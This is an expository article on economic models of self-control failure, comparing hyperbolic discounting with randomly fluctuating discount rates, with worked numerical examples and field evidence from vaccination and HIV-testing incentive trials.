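# Fluctuating discount rates and changing preferences as a model of self-control failure

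## Discounting, preference reversals and failures of self-control

An intertemporal choice is a choice between outcomes that arrive at different times, such as a small payment this week and a bigger one next year. People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. The discount rate, written ρ (rho), measures how fast the value falls with delay, so a person with a high discount rate is impatient.

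People also decide to wait for a larger, later reward, then take the smaller, sooner one when it comes within reach, and often regret it. The best-known explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate depends on how far away the reward is. Another is that the rate itself varies from moment to moment, so a person's choice depends on her rate at the time. Models that draw the rate from a probability distribution in this way are called random discounting models. Both explanations depart from the same standard model, which needs to be described first.

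### Exponential discounting

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the standard model of discounting in 1937. Earlier writers had explained impatience by motives such as the uncertainty of life, the discomfort of self-denial and a weak imagination for future wants. Samuelson replaced these with a single number, the discount rate ρ, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. A reward worth u on the day it arrives is worth u·e^(−ρt) to someone who must wait a time t for it. The weight on a reward one period away is the discount factor, δ = e^(−ρ). At a rate of 0.3 a year, the discount factor is about 0.74, so each year of waiting reduces the remaining value by about a quarter.

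Samuelson's article was about how to measure utility (the satisfaction a person gets from an outcome). *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) argues that the theory of discounting arose from it almost by accident. Samuelson did not claim that people really maximise a discounted sum of this kind, and he called the assumption "completely arbitrary". Economists adopted the formula anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

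Its most important property shows up with two dated rewards. Take a choice between $100 today and $200 in two years, and let the dollars stand for how much the rewards are worth to the person. (Strictly, the theory discounts utility and not money, since anyone who can borrow and lend should discount money at the market rate of interest.) At ρ = 0.3 a year the $200 is worth 200·e^(−0.6), or about $110, and she waits. Now add six years to both delays. The $100 is worth about $16.50 to her today and the $200 about $18.10, and she still prefers to wait. Both values have shrunk, but in the same proportion. If s is the delay before the smaller reward, the ratio of the two values is

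200·e^(−ρ(s+2)) / 100·e^(−ρs) = 2·e^(−2ρ),

and s has dropped out. Only the two years between the rewards matter. The person waits if her rate is below about 0.35 a year, where the ratio equals one, and takes the $100 if it is above. That dividing line is the break-even rate, ρ*. It is the same whether the rewards are near or far.

She therefore keeps her plans. If she chooses today to receive $200 in eight years over $100 in six, then in six years she will face a choice between $100 immediately and $200 in two years. If her discount rate has not changed, she will still choose the $200. Economists call this time consistency, meaning that a plan made now is still preferred when the time comes to carry it out. In a passage that Fievet quotes, Samuelson remarks that a person who discounts afresh from every new moment will still make the decisions she would have made at the start.

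### Strotz's result

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that exponential discounting is the only kind with this property, provided that the weight on a future reward depends only on how far away it is. He imagined a person who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over a period and may reconsider the plan at any point.

Let λ(d) be the weight a person gives to a reward at delay d. When she plans between two future dates, her choice depends on the ratio of their weights, λ(d₂)/λ(d₁). After a time h, both dates are closer and the ratio is λ(d₂−h)/λ(d₁−h). She will always want to keep her plan only if the two ratios are equal for every pair of dates and every h. This means that the passage of time must multiply all the weights by the same constant. Only λ(d) = k^d has this property, which is exponential discounting with k = δ. In Strotz's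 illustration, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 has to be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. With any other function of delay, she will make some plan that she later wants to abandon, even though she has learned nothing new.

People often forget the proviso about delay, which matters because weights can also depend on the calendar date. Strotz, for example, might give extra weight to champagne on September 26 because that is his birthday. This weight does not change as the date approaches, so it does not make him change his plans. Ericson and Laibson (2018) explain in *Intertemporal Choice* that exponential discounting is sufficient but not necessary for consistent preferences, since a person's successive selves might all agree on some other set of weights for the same dates.

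Exponential discounting guarantees consistent preferences only if the person has the same discount function at every date. Frederick and colleagues point out in a footnote that someone who discounts at one constant rate today and a different constant rate tomorrow discounts exponentially on both days, but her preferences are inconsistent.

### Hyperbolic discounting and a reversal in numbers

Most people would take a hypothetical certified check for $100 today over one for $200 in two years, but would not take $100 in six years over $200 in eight. Fischer (1999) cites this finding in *Read This Paper Even Later*. No single exponential discount rate can produce both choices, because the first requires a rate above 0.35 a year and the second a rate below it.

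Hyperbolic discounting can produce preference reversals. Psychologists proposed several versions. The simplest in common use multiplies the value of a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + αt), where α sets how steep the curve is. Its discount rate at delay t is α/(1 + αt). With α = 1 and time in years, that is 100% a year for a reward close at hand and about 14% a year for one six years off. Here is how someone with this discount curve values the two checks as they approach.

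| Years until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $200, two years later | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.3 | 22.2 | the $200 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 40.0 | the $200 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | neither |
| ½ | 66.7 | 57.1 | the $100 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | the $100 |

For five years she plans to wait for the larger check. One year before the smaller check is due, she is indifferent between the two, and after that she prefers the $100. Her preference switches only because time has passed, which is called a preference reversal.

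There is a good deal of evidence that discount rates fall with delay. Frederick and colleagues describe a 1981 study in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money after a delay would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 for a month, $50 for a year and $100 for ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Researchers have also observed preference reversals in humans and pigeons.

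Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Daniel Read (2001) measured discounting over two years and then separately over the three eight-month periods that make up the two years. He found roughly equal rates in the three periods, with no sign of a decline, but people discounted more in total when the interval was divided. Most of the experiments on human reversals that Frederick and colleagues review presented the near choice and the distant choice in the same sitting. The researchers then assume that the same people would switch if they were asked again once the distant choice had become near. That inference is sound only if the discount function doesn't change in the meantime.

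Economists tend to prefer a simpler form with two parameters, quasi-hyperbolic or (β, δ) discounting. A reward now has a weight of 1, and a reward t periods away has a weight of β·δ^t, with β below 1. All delayed rewards are multiplied by the same β, in addition to being discounted exponentially. With β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. The extra weight on the present is usually called present bias. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and David Laibson applied it to a single person's successive selves in 1997.

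Ericson and Laibson illustrate preference reversal with a choice between exercise and a nap. Exercise causes discomfort worth −6 on the day and brings a health benefit worth 8 later, with β = ½ and, for simplicity, δ = 1. Exercising today is worth −6 + ½·8 = −2, so the person naps. Exercising tomorrow is worth ½·(−6 + 8) = 1, so she plans to exercise then. When tomorrow comes, exercising is again worth −2, and she naps again.

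### Naive, sophisticated and pre-committed agents

What happens next depends on whether she sees it coming. Strotz described the possibilities, though the labels now in use are later than his article. Hernández and Possamaï (2021), in *Me, myself and I*, give compact definitions:

- The naive agent revises her plan whenever her preferences change, and never takes into account that she will revise it again.
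- The sophisticated agent foresees the revisions and chooses with them in mind, so that the plan she settles on is one she will keep.
- The pre-committed agent fixes her plan at the start and does not revise it.

Strotz called the person who does not recognise the conflict a spendthrift. The sophisticated agent, in his words, looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Pre-commitment requires a way to remove or penalise the later option. Strotz, for example, had his university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up.

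Foresight alone does not always help. In the exercise example, a sophisticated agent with no means of commitment naps every day, just as the naive agent does, although she expects to. Foresight can make a difference with a chore that is worth doing today if the alternative is never doing it. The naive agent puts it off each day because she believes she will do it tomorrow. Fischer points out that if a sophisticated agent realises she would keep postponing the chore for ever, her best course is to do it at once. Even then, she may delay a little if she can count on a later self to finish it.

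Most people are probably somewhere in between. A partly naive agent knows she will be present-biased in future but underestimates how much. In Ericson and Laibson's notation, she believes her future β lies between its true value and 1.

### What counts as weakness of will

Three people could all plan to wait for the $200 and then take the $100 on the day. The first knows years ahead that she will take the $100, dislikes the prospect and has no way to prevent it. The second sincerely expects to wait and is surprised by her own behaviour. The third has stopped caring about what she was saving for, takes the money with a clear head and is still glad of it years later. People might ordinarily call all three weak-willed. Because they all made the same choice, a record of their choices alone would not distinguish them.

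Fischer offers a useful test for self-control problems that people foresee. A person has one if she looks ahead at what she expects to do and wishes it would be different. Regret is weak evidence of a problem, because everyone would like to have done more work already. By Fischer's test, many students have a self-control problem. In a 1984 survey that Fischer cites, about half of the American university students asked called procrastination a moderate or worse personal problem, and nearly two-thirds wanted to do less of it on tasks such as term papers. The test misses people who are fully naive, because they expect to behave well and so have nothing to complain of until afterwards.

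The person who is still glad does not seem to have failed at anything. A commenter on *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, an internet forum post about the psychologist George Ainslie's work, insists on this point. Akrasia, the philosophers' term for weakness of will, means acting against one's own better judgment, so someone who wholeheartedly endorses favouring the near future may be imprudent without being akratic.

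A preference reversal alone does not show that either choice was a mistake. To call one of them bad, one needs a discount rate at which to value both options, and the theory of discounting does not specify which rate to use. Strotz thought the problem might have no answer. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared her to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the estate and is always the next to die. In practice, he suggested trusting people's judgment about how to divide things between future dates, as long as none of the dates is close. Ericson and Laibson avoid "present bias" as a general label because "bias" implies that the behaviour is a mistake, and they list the right standard of welfare among the field's open questions.

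If a person's discount rate fluctuates, we can use her mean rate as the benchmark. A choice is then bad if it is worse than the alternative when both are valued at that rate. This benchmark is a convention and doesn't establish what is good for her. She could be too impatient on average, and if her goals change as well as her rate, the mean may not be the right standard.

### A curved function or a changing rate

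On the hyperbolic account, the woman who planned to wait for the $200 but took the $100 has had the same discount function all along. The curve of that function produces the reversal, so every time she faces these two checks, she will switch a year before the smaller one falls due.

In the rival account, she discounts exponentially at each moment, but her rate fluctuates. Suppose her mean rate is 0.3 a year, which was also her rate when she made the plan, and on the day of the choice it happens to be 0.5. The $200 is then worth about $74 to her, so she takes the $100. At her mean rate the $200 was worth $110, so by the benchmark this is a bad choice. A commenter on the same forum post had informally suggested something similar, that the real trouble is how much people vary from moment to moment around a fairly steady average. Strotz also came close to this idea. He supposed that most people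 learn to behave like exponential discounters, and he attributed their splurges and binges to lapses in which they briefly revert to their untrained discount function.

Either hyperbolic discounting or a fluctuating discount rate can explain a single broken plan, but they imply different behavior on the next occasion. The hyperbolic discounter will give in again, while the person with a fluctuating rate will wait on some days and give in on others, giving in whenever her rate is above the break-even rate of 0.35.

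## From a distribution of discount rates to the probability of a bad choice

To calculate how often a person with a fluctuating discount rate gives in, we need the distribution of her rates and the break-even rate for the choice she faces.

### The break-even rate

Suppose she can have a reward x now or a larger reward y after a delay k. At a discount rate ρ, the later reward is worth y·e^(−ρk) to her, and she is indifferent when this equals x. Solving y·e^(−ρ*k) = x for the rate gives

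ρ* = ln(y/x) / k.

The break-even rate depends only on the offer. It is the continuously compounded interest rate at which x would grow into y over the delay, so she waits when this rate is higher than her own discount rate. For $100 now or $200 in two years, the break-even rate is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 a year, which is the dividing line from the earlier example.

Now let her rate at the moment of choice be a random draw. Let F be the cumulative distribution of her rates, so that F(r) is the probability that her rate is r or lower. She takes the sooner reward if her draw is above ρ*, which has probability

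P(sooner) = 1 − F(ρ*).

She applies the drawn rate to the whole delay. Changes in her rate during the wait make no difference, provided she chooses once and can't change her mind.

A choice is bad if it differs from the one she would make at her mean discount rate. If her mean is below ρ*, the bad choice is to take the sooner reward, which has probability 1 − F(ρ*). If her mean is above ρ*, the bad choice is to wait, which has probability F(ρ*). A person who is usually very impatient can therefore make a bad choice by being unusually patient one day.

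### 100 now or 110 in a month

Take a choice between 100 now and 110 in a month. The break-even rate is ln(1.1), or about 9.5% a month. Suppose the person's rates have a mean of 5% a month and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that they follow a normal distribution. (A rate of 5% a month is about 60% a year, which is high for a bank loan but far below the rates that Thaler's respondents implied for a one-month delay.)

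At her mean rate, the 110 is worth 110·e^(−0.05), or about 104.6, so by the benchmark she should wait. The break-even rate is 4.5 points above her mean, or about 0.91 standard deviations. Because her rate is normally distributed, it exceeds break-even about 18% of the time, and on those occasions she takes the 100. Each time, she gives up something worth 4.6 more by her own benchmark.

The normal distribution is convenient, but it allows negative rates. With these numbers, her rate is below zero about 16% of the time. On those days she would rather receive 100 in a month than 100 today. People do save up treats, but this preference is surely too common here. *Random Discounted Expected Utility* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza, 2023) also starts from a normal distribution, interprets negative rates as a liking for delay, and gives the truncated normal and the beta distribution as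 alternatives. The choice of distribution affects the answer quite a lot, as these calculations for the same offer show.

| Distribution of her monthly rate | Probability that she takes the 100 |
|---|---|
| Normal, mean 5%, standard deviation 5 points | 18% |
| The same normal without its negative rates (mean now 6.4%, standard deviation 4.0 points) | 22% |
| Gamma, mean 5%, standard deviation 5 points | 15% |
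| Log-normal, mean 5%, standard deviation 5 points | 12% |

The gamma and log-normal distributions have no negative rates and a long tail of high ones. A person whose discount rates follow either distribution is more patient than her mean rate implies on most days and extremely impatient on a few. The 18% is best treated as an illustration, because calculating it from a mean and a standard deviation requires assuming the shape of the distribution.

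The calculation also uses the amounts as measures of satisfaction. If they are sums of money, and extra money is worth less to her the more she gets, the break-even rate is lower. For example, if her satisfaction grows with the square root of the amount, the break-even rate is half as high, about 4.8% a month, and she takes the 100 about 52% of the time. Taking the 100 would then not be a bad choice, because it is slightly better at her mean rate of 5%.

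Apesteguia and colleagues give an example of two people choosing between 71.5 now and 80 one period later. One has a discount rate of 0.094 and the other 0.105, but only the person with the lower rate takes the 71.5, because her utility function is much more curved. Apesteguia and colleagues therefore draw the discount rate and the curvature jointly. For any given curvature there is a break-even rate ρ*, and the formula 1 − F(ρ*) applies as before. They then average this probability over the distribution of curvatures.

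### A random rate or a noisy choice

Her discount rate need not fluctuate at all for her to take the 100 on 18% of occasions. Suppose it is always 5%, but she makes random errors when she compares the two options. This is choice noise. In the usual version, called the logit model, an independent random error is added to the discounted value of each option and she picks the higher total. The probability that she waits is

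P(wait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(V_L − V_S))),

where V_L and V_S are the values of the later and the sooner reward at her fixed rate, and c is larger when her errors are smaller. Here the values are 104.6 and 100. With c at about 0.32, she waits 82% of the time and takes the 100 the other 18%. No amount of data on this one choice could separate the two explanations.

A choice between 110 today and 100 today can distinguish a fluctuating discount rate from choice noise. A person whose only source of randomness is her discount rate always takes the 110, because no discount rate makes the 100 better. The person with choice noise takes the 100 about 4% of the time.

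The two explanations also differ in whether she made a mistake. With choice noise, she did, because she preferred the 110 even as she took the 100. With a random rate, she took what she wanted at the time, and the choice was bad only by the standard of her usual rate. Lu and Saito (2018) similarly argue in *Random Intertemporal Choice* that a person whose discounting is random may behave as if her discounting were fixed and her utility random, but that an economist judging her welfare should treat the two cases differently.

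Choice noise of this kind can make a more impatient person *more* likely to wait. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) showed this in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2018.

In their example, someone chooses between two streams of income. Both pay $15,000 a year, but one pays an extra $6,000 in year 10 and the other an extra $5,000 in year 5. If her discount rate is below about 4% a year, she prefers to wait for the $6,000. As her rate rises above that, she ought to become steadily less likely to wait. The table compares choice noise (with c = 0.002 per dollar) with a random rate (normal, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points). Both settings are illustrative, and the rates compound yearly, as in the paper.

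| Yearly discount rate (fixed, or mean if random) | Value of the later extra minus the sooner extra | Probability of waiting, choice noise | Probability of waiting, random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$234 | 39% | 45% |
| 10% | −$791 | 17% | 26% |
| 19% | −$1,042 | 11% | 6% |
| 30% | −$911 | 14% | under 1% |
| 50% | −$554 | 25% | under 1% |

With choice noise, the probability of waiting falls until the rate reaches about 19% and then rises again. The noise is added to the values of the two options, so the probability depends only on the difference between those values. A very impatient person places almost no value on the extra in year 5 and even less on the extra in year 10. The difference between them therefore shrinks while the noise stays the same size, and the probability of waiting approaches one half.

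This makes it hard to estimate discount rates from choices. A 17% chance of waiting fits both a rate of 10% and another somewhere between 30% and 50%. If someone hardly ever waits, the estimate from this pair of streams cannot go above 19%, however impatient she is.

The problem can't arise when the discount rate is random. If every rate in the distribution rises by the same amount, the draws that were above the break-even rate stay above it, and some that were below may cross it, so the probability of taking the sooner reward can't fall. Apesteguia and Ballester prove this for any model that puts the randomness in the preference parameter (they call these random parameter models), as long as low values of the parameter favour one option and high values the other.

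An earlier paper by Apesteguia and Ballester, *Discrete Choice Estimation of Time Preferences* (2014), shows that the anomaly disappears when the sooner reward is immediate, as in the choice between 100 now and 110 in a month. The 100 is never discounted, so the difference between the two values keeps moving in its favour as the discount rate rises. When both rewards are delayed, the anomaly exists, but often only at absurdly high discount rates. In an experiment they examined, 253 Danish adults chose between payments at most about two years away, and the lowest rate at which the anomaly appeared was 425% a year. The estimated discount rate was nearly the same whether they assumed choice noise (27% a year) or a random rate (26%). If the sooner payment had been five years away instead of one month, the anomaly would have begun at about 24% a year, close to a typical estimate.

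Random parameter models cannot explain why people sometimes pick an option that is worse in every respect. One remedy is to add a small probability that a person slips and makes the opposite choice. In the Danish data, the estimated probability of a slip was 6% in the model with a random discount rate and 23% in the model with choice noise.

Their results on attitudes to risk are more worrying, because there the anomaly appears at ordinary levels of risk aversion. In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, which also concerns risk, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) reply that some of the criticism is valid but may have gone too far.

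Noise can also multiply the values instead of adding to them. Pennesi (2021), in *Intertemporal discrete choice*, shows that this version avoids the anomaly for choices between two dated rewards. It is easy to see why if we take logarithms. With multiplicative noise, she waits if

ln(y/x) − ρk + η > 0,

where η is the random error. Dividing by k turns this into ρ − η/k < ρ*. She behaves exactly as if her discount rate fluctuated by η/k. For a single delay, then, multiplicative noise and a random rate are the same model, and an experimenter would have to vary the delay to tell them apart. If the errors are the same size at every delay, the apparent fluctuation in her rate gets smaller as the delay gets longer. With a truly random rate, it does not.

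The assumed type of noise can considerably change the estimate of present bias. Pennesi reanalysed choices from an experiment by Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen, using the (β, δ) formula. In this formula, β is the weight on everything that is not immediate, so a lower β means a stronger present bias. The estimate of β was 0.64 with additive noise and 0.53 with multiplicative noise.

Apesteguia and colleagues later tested their random-parameter model on the Danish choices and on a second experiment, in which people divided a sum of money between two dates. It fitted the Danish choices better than the models with additive noise. Its estimates for individuals were reasonable and agreed closely with simpler estimates based on where each person switched from one option to the other in a list of choices. The additive-noise estimates agreed only weakly with the simpler ones and were implausible for some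 people. In the second experiment, many people put all the money on one date and many others split it. The random-parameter model explained both patterns, but the additive-noise models left much of the splitting unexplained.

This is good evidence that a spread of discount rates describes such data better than a single rate plus noise, but much weaker evidence that any one person's rate fluctuates, because the spread could come from differences between people.

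### Recovering the rates from the choices

So far we have assumed a distribution of rates and calculated choices from it, but an observer has to infer the distribution from the choices. With exponential discounting this is straightforward in principle, because every offer has a known break-even rate, and the frequency of sooner choices gives the share of rates above it. If a person takes 100 now over 105 in a month about half the time, her median rate is about 4.9% a month. If she also takes 100 now over 110 in a month 18% of the time, then 18% of her rates are above 9.5%. If we assume a normal distribution, these two frequencies give us its mean and standard deviation. Without that assumption, we would need more offers to trace out the curve point by point.

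Lu and Saito prove a much more general result. In their model each draw is an entire discount function, with a separate weight for every future period, and it need not be exponential. They show that choices between pairs of options are enough to identify the whole distribution of these functions. The discounted value of an option that pays in several future periods is a sum of the person's discount weights, each multiplied by the amount paid in that period. An observer who sees how often the person chooses the option over each possible immediate payment learns how often the sum exceeds that payment, and so learns the sum's distribution. If he knows the distribution of every such sum, he can recover the joint distribution of the weights by the Cramér–Wold theorem.

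The result also extends to people whose tastes and discounting both vary. Options that differ in only one period involve no trade-off over time, so any randomness in choosing between them must come from tastes. The randomness in other choices that varying tastes don't explain comes from discounting.

Pairs are enough, but the proof uses the choice probabilities for an unlimited number of them, which no experiment can collect. The proof also assumes that people choose without error. If they do make errors, some of those errors will look like variation in their discount rates or tastes.

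Lu and Saito then ask how to test whether every draw is exponential. With a fixed discount function, a simple test is stationarity. Delaying both options by the same amount should not change an exponential discounter's choice. The obvious version for random choices, which they call Stochastic Stationarity, is that the delay should not change the *probability* of each choice. A person who takes 100 now over 110 in a month 18% of the time should also take 100 in six months over 110 in seven 18% of the time.

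Choice frequencies can stay the same when both options are delayed equally, even if hardly any of the discount functions drawn are exponential. In Lu and Saito's counterexample, every draw has the same total discounting over each pair of periods, but the split within the pair is random. The rate for the first period is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and the rate for the second is 2 minus that, after which the pattern repeats. If both options are delayed by one period, someone with a high rate followed by a low one now faces the low rate first, and someone with the opposite pattern faces the high rate first. Some choices switch from sooner to later, but just as many switch the other way, so the frequencies don't change.

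A second test catches such cases. People choose among 81 now, 90 in one month and 100 in two months, so each month of waiting adds about 11%. An exponential discounter whose monthly discount factor is above 0.9 chooses the 100, and one whose factor is below 0.9 chooses the 81. No exponential discounter strictly prefers the 90. It is the best option only for someone who is patient about the first month and impatient about the second. For example, with discount factors of 0.95 and then 0.80, the three options are worth 81, 85.5 and 76. Lu and Saito call the requirement that people never choose the middle option Decreasing Impatience, because it means that the discount rate never rises from one period to the next.

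Hyperbolic discounters pass this second test, Decreasing Impatience, since their rates fall with delay, but they fail Stochastic Stationarity. Only exponential discounting passes both. Decreasing Impatience means that in every draw the rate falls or stays the same from one period to the next. Stochastic Stationarity means that the distribution of rates is the same in every period. If the rate fell in some draws, the distribution would shift downwards, which Stochastic Stationarity rules out. So the rate must be constant in every draw. If Stochastic Stationarity holds only when all the rewards are already delayed, the two tests together identify the (β, δ) form instead.

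These tests use choices that people make at about the same time, and a person can pass them without keeping her plans. For choices made at different dates, Lu and Saito add the condition that the frequencies be the same at each date. But suppose a woman chooses in January between 100 in June and 110 in July, and chooses again in June with a fresh draw of her discount rate. If she chooses to wait 82% of the time at each date, she meets the condition but still abandons 18% of her plans to wait.

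### Variation within a person and between people

Lu and Saito point out that the distribution in their model can describe either one person whose discounting changes from one occasion to the next or a population of people who each discount differently. The formula and the choice frequencies are the same in both cases.

If 18% of a crowd take 100 now over 110 in a month, everyone may be giving in on 18% of occasions, or 18% of the people may have steady discount rates above 9.5% a month and always take the 100. The second case involves no failure of self-control, since nobody breaks a plan or makes a bad choice when each person chooses according to her own mean rate.

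Mixed cases are more realistic. Suppose people's mean rates differ with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each person's rate fluctuates around her mean with a standard deviation of 3. The variances add (16 + 9 = 25), so the overall standard deviation is still 5 points and people still choose the 100 in 18% of choices. The table compares the three cases, assuming normal distributions, an overall mean of 5% and a new draw of the rate on each occasion.

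| Where the variation lies | Share who take the 100 on a given occasion | Share who choose differently on two occasions | Choices that are bad by the person's own mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All within each person | 18% | 30% | 18% |
| Partly within, partly between | 18% | 18% | 13% |
| All between people | 18% | none | none |

The 13% in the mixed case includes about 4% in which people with high mean rates wait because their discount rate is unusually low that day. An observer who has only one choice from each person sees the same 18% in every case and cannot tell how many choices were bad.

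Observing the same people again helps distinguish changing discount rates from fixed differences between people, because people with fixed rates would not switch their choices. Collecting aggregate figures twice does not help. Lu and Saito cite a two-year field study by Meier and Sprenger in which individuals' discounting changed but the overall distribution of discount factors stayed the same, so comparing only the two distributions would have missed the changes.

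Someone asked the same question twice in ten minutes may remember her first answer or still be in the same mood, so consistent answers do not prove that her discount rate is steady over weeks. If she switches, the cause may be choice noise. To attribute the switching to her discount rate, an experimenter would also need to know how often she contradicts herself when both rewards arrive on the same day, since discounting cannot affect those choices.

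## When a small change in incentives tips the choice

As before, the person's discount rate has a mean of 5% a month and a standard deviation of 5 points. She takes 100 now on 18% of occasions when the later reward is 110, and on 51% when it is 105. Raising the later reward from 105 to 110, an increase of less than 5%, therefore prevents about two-thirds of her impatient choices. Another five units may prevent far fewer, depending on how many of her discount-rate draws they affect.

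### How many draws lie near the break-even rate

The probability that she takes the sooner reward is P = 1 − F(ρ*), where ρ* = ln(y/x)/k. Each extra unit of the later reward y raises the break-even rate by about 1/(ky). Her choice changes only if her draw lies between the old break-even rate and the new one. With a lower draw she would have waited anyway, and with a higher one she still takes the 100. The density f measures how thickly her draws lie around a given rate, so

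dP/dy = −f(ρ*) / (ky).

When the later reward is 105, adding one unit to it raises the break-even rate by about 0.95 percentage points. About 8% of her discount-rate draws fall within each percentage point around that rate, so the extra unit lowers the probability that she takes the sooner reward by about 7.6 percentage points.

The table shows the probability that she takes the 100 for larger increases and for three different standard deviations. The distribution is normal with a mean of 5% in every case.

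| Later reward | Standard deviation 2 points | Standard deviation 5 points | Standard deviation 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 52.4% | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| 110 | 1.2% | 18.2% | 32.5% |
| 115 | under 0.1% | 3.6% | 18.5% |
| 120 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.3% |

If her discount rates are tightly bunched, raising the reward from 105 to 110 almost eliminates the impatient choice, because just over half of her draws lie between the two break-even rates. If her rates are widely dispersed, she still takes the 100 about a third of the time after the increase. Raising the reward from 115 to 120 has almost no effect on the person with a standard deviation of 2 points, who already waits practically every time, but it halves the probability that the person with a standard deviation of 10 points takes the 100.

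Not all of these choices are bad. At her mean rate, 105 in a month is worth 99.9, so by the benchmark she should narrowly prefer the 100, though it hardly matters which she takes. When the later reward is 110, she takes the 100 less often, but doing so is more clearly a mistake because it costs her 4.6 by the same benchmark.

The effect of a bonus also depends on the delay. Raising the later reward by 1% raises the break-even rate by about one point a month if the wait is one month, but by only a twelfth of a point if the wait is a year. A small bonus therefore has little effect on her choice when the wait is long, unless her rates are nearly always very close to the break-even rate.

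A bigger bonus also doesn't always have a bigger effect. Suppose she has only two moods, with a discount rate of 2% a month on most days and 40% on bad days. Raising the later reward from 105 to 145 changes nothing, because she still waits on good days and gives in on bad ones. Raising it from 145 to 150 makes her wait every time, because she prefers 150 in a month to 100 now even at the 40% rate.

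Whoever pays the bonus also pays it when she would have waited anyway. With a standard deviation of 5 points, raising the reward from 105 to 110 costs about 12.5 for each choice it changes, while raising it from 115 to 120 costs about 155.

### A cost or a delay on the sooner reward

A fee c for taking the sooner reward works in much the same way, raising the break-even rate to ln(y/(x − c))/k. If the later reward is 105, a fee of 5 raises the break-even rate from 4.9% to 10.0% a month. A bonus of 5 would raise it slightly less, because 5 is a smaller share of 105 than of 100. With the fee, she takes the sooner reward 16% of the time, and pays the fee only on those occasions.

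If she has to wait a time d for the sooner reward, while the later one still arrives at k, the break-even rate becomes ln(y/x)/(k − d). A delay of half a month doubles the rate to 9.8%, and she takes the 100 about 17% of the time. A delay of one day only reduces her probability of taking it from 51% to just under 50%.

A present-biased person can react very differently to that one-day delay. Suppose her β is 0.9 and she does not otherwise discount. She values the later 105 at 94.5, so she takes the 100 now. If the 100 comes tomorrow instead, and tomorrow no longer counts as the present, she values it at only 90 and waits for the 105. A very short delay to the sooner reward therefore distinguishes the two explanations better than a small bonus, which can change either kind of person's choice.

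### Small rewards in the field

Most of the field evidence concerns tasks that are a nuisance today and useful later. Let h be the trouble of doing the task, m a small reward paid on the spot, and B a benefit that arrives after a delay k. A person does the task if B·e^(−ρk) is greater than h − m, so her break-even rate is

ρ* = ln(B/(h − m)) / k.

The reward cancels part of the trouble, and if it cancels all of it, she does the task at any discount rate. Suppose the trouble is worth 10 and the benefit, which comes in a month, is worth 10.5. If her discount rate has the usual mean and standard deviation of 5, she stays at home 51% of the time. A gift worth 1 reduces that to about 2%. We should therefore judge the size of an incentive against the trouble of the task, because comparing it with the eventual benefit can be misleading.

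Thornton (2008), in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, tested how large an incentive people need to collect a medical result. In rural Malawi in 2004, nurses took samples for HIV tests in people's homes. Each person then drew a token from a bag to determine the value of a voucher, from nothing to three dollars, which they could redeem only by collecting a result. The average voucher was worth about a dollar, roughly a day's wage. Two to four months later, people could collect their results for about a week from tents at randomly chosen places, on average two kilometres away.

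Of the 2,812 people in the main sample, 22% had drawn a zero, and 34% of these collected their results. A voucher of any value raised attendance by 43 percentage points on average. Even a ten-cent voucher raised attendance more than living close to the tent did. Thornton also estimated the two effects separately, and found that having a voucher added 31 points and each dollar of its value added another 9.

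*Improving immunisation coverage in rural India* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial involving a task that parents must repeat, since a full course of childhood vaccines takes at least five visits. In the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, where government nurses were often absent, a charity ran reliable monthly immunisation camps in 30 randomly chosen villages. In 30 others, it ran the same camps and gave parents a kilogram of lentils, worth about a dollar or three-quarters of a day's wage, for each immunisation, and a set of metal plates when the child completed the course. Another 74 villages served as controls.

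About 18 months later, 6% of children aged one to three in the control villages had all their vaccines, against 18% in the villages with camps alone and 39% in those with camps and lentils. The lentils led more parents to continue, but not more to start. Without the lentils, 78% of children in the camp villages had at least one injection, and 23% of those children finished. With the lentils, 74% had at least one, and 52% of those finished.

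The charity also spent less per fully immunised child with the lentils ($27.94) than without them ($55.83), because the nurse and her assistant had to stay for three hours however few children came.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the result to procrastination. Parents who had brought a child two or three times evidently had no strong objection to vaccines, but they kept putting off a slightly inconvenient errand. The lentils changed the net benefit of going from slightly negative to slightly positive. This fits the density result if many families were close to indifferent on a given camp day.

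The model fits less well if parents thought the benefit of vaccination was large. Suppose the benefit came a year later and they valued it at ten times the trouble of going. The break-even discount rate would be about 19% a month, and someone with our usual distribution of rates would stay at home on only about one day in 400. Either parents were not very convinced of the benefit, or they were comparing this month's camp with next month's, in which case the gain from going now was much smaller.

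### Later trials and reviews

The Udaipur result did not hold in every programme. In *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge*, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2025) tested 75 combinations of mobile-phone credit, text reminders and village "ambassadors" who spread the word, across 915 villages in the Indian state of Haryana. The credit totalled 250 or 450 rupees over five immunisations, either in equal payments or in payments that rose towards the end of the course. On average, only the 450-rupee total in rising payments clearly worked. Equal payments of 90 rupees did not, although the experimenters had chosen that sum to match the price of a kilogram of lentils.

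The density result may explain this. Before the trial, about 86% of children in the area had at least three vaccines, but parents reported that only 39% had the measles vaccine, the last in the sequence. With equal payments, much of the money went to early visits that most parents already made. The rising schedule shifted money to later visits, when more parents were giving up. A simpler explanation is that some parents did not know about the payments, since there was no large information campaign.

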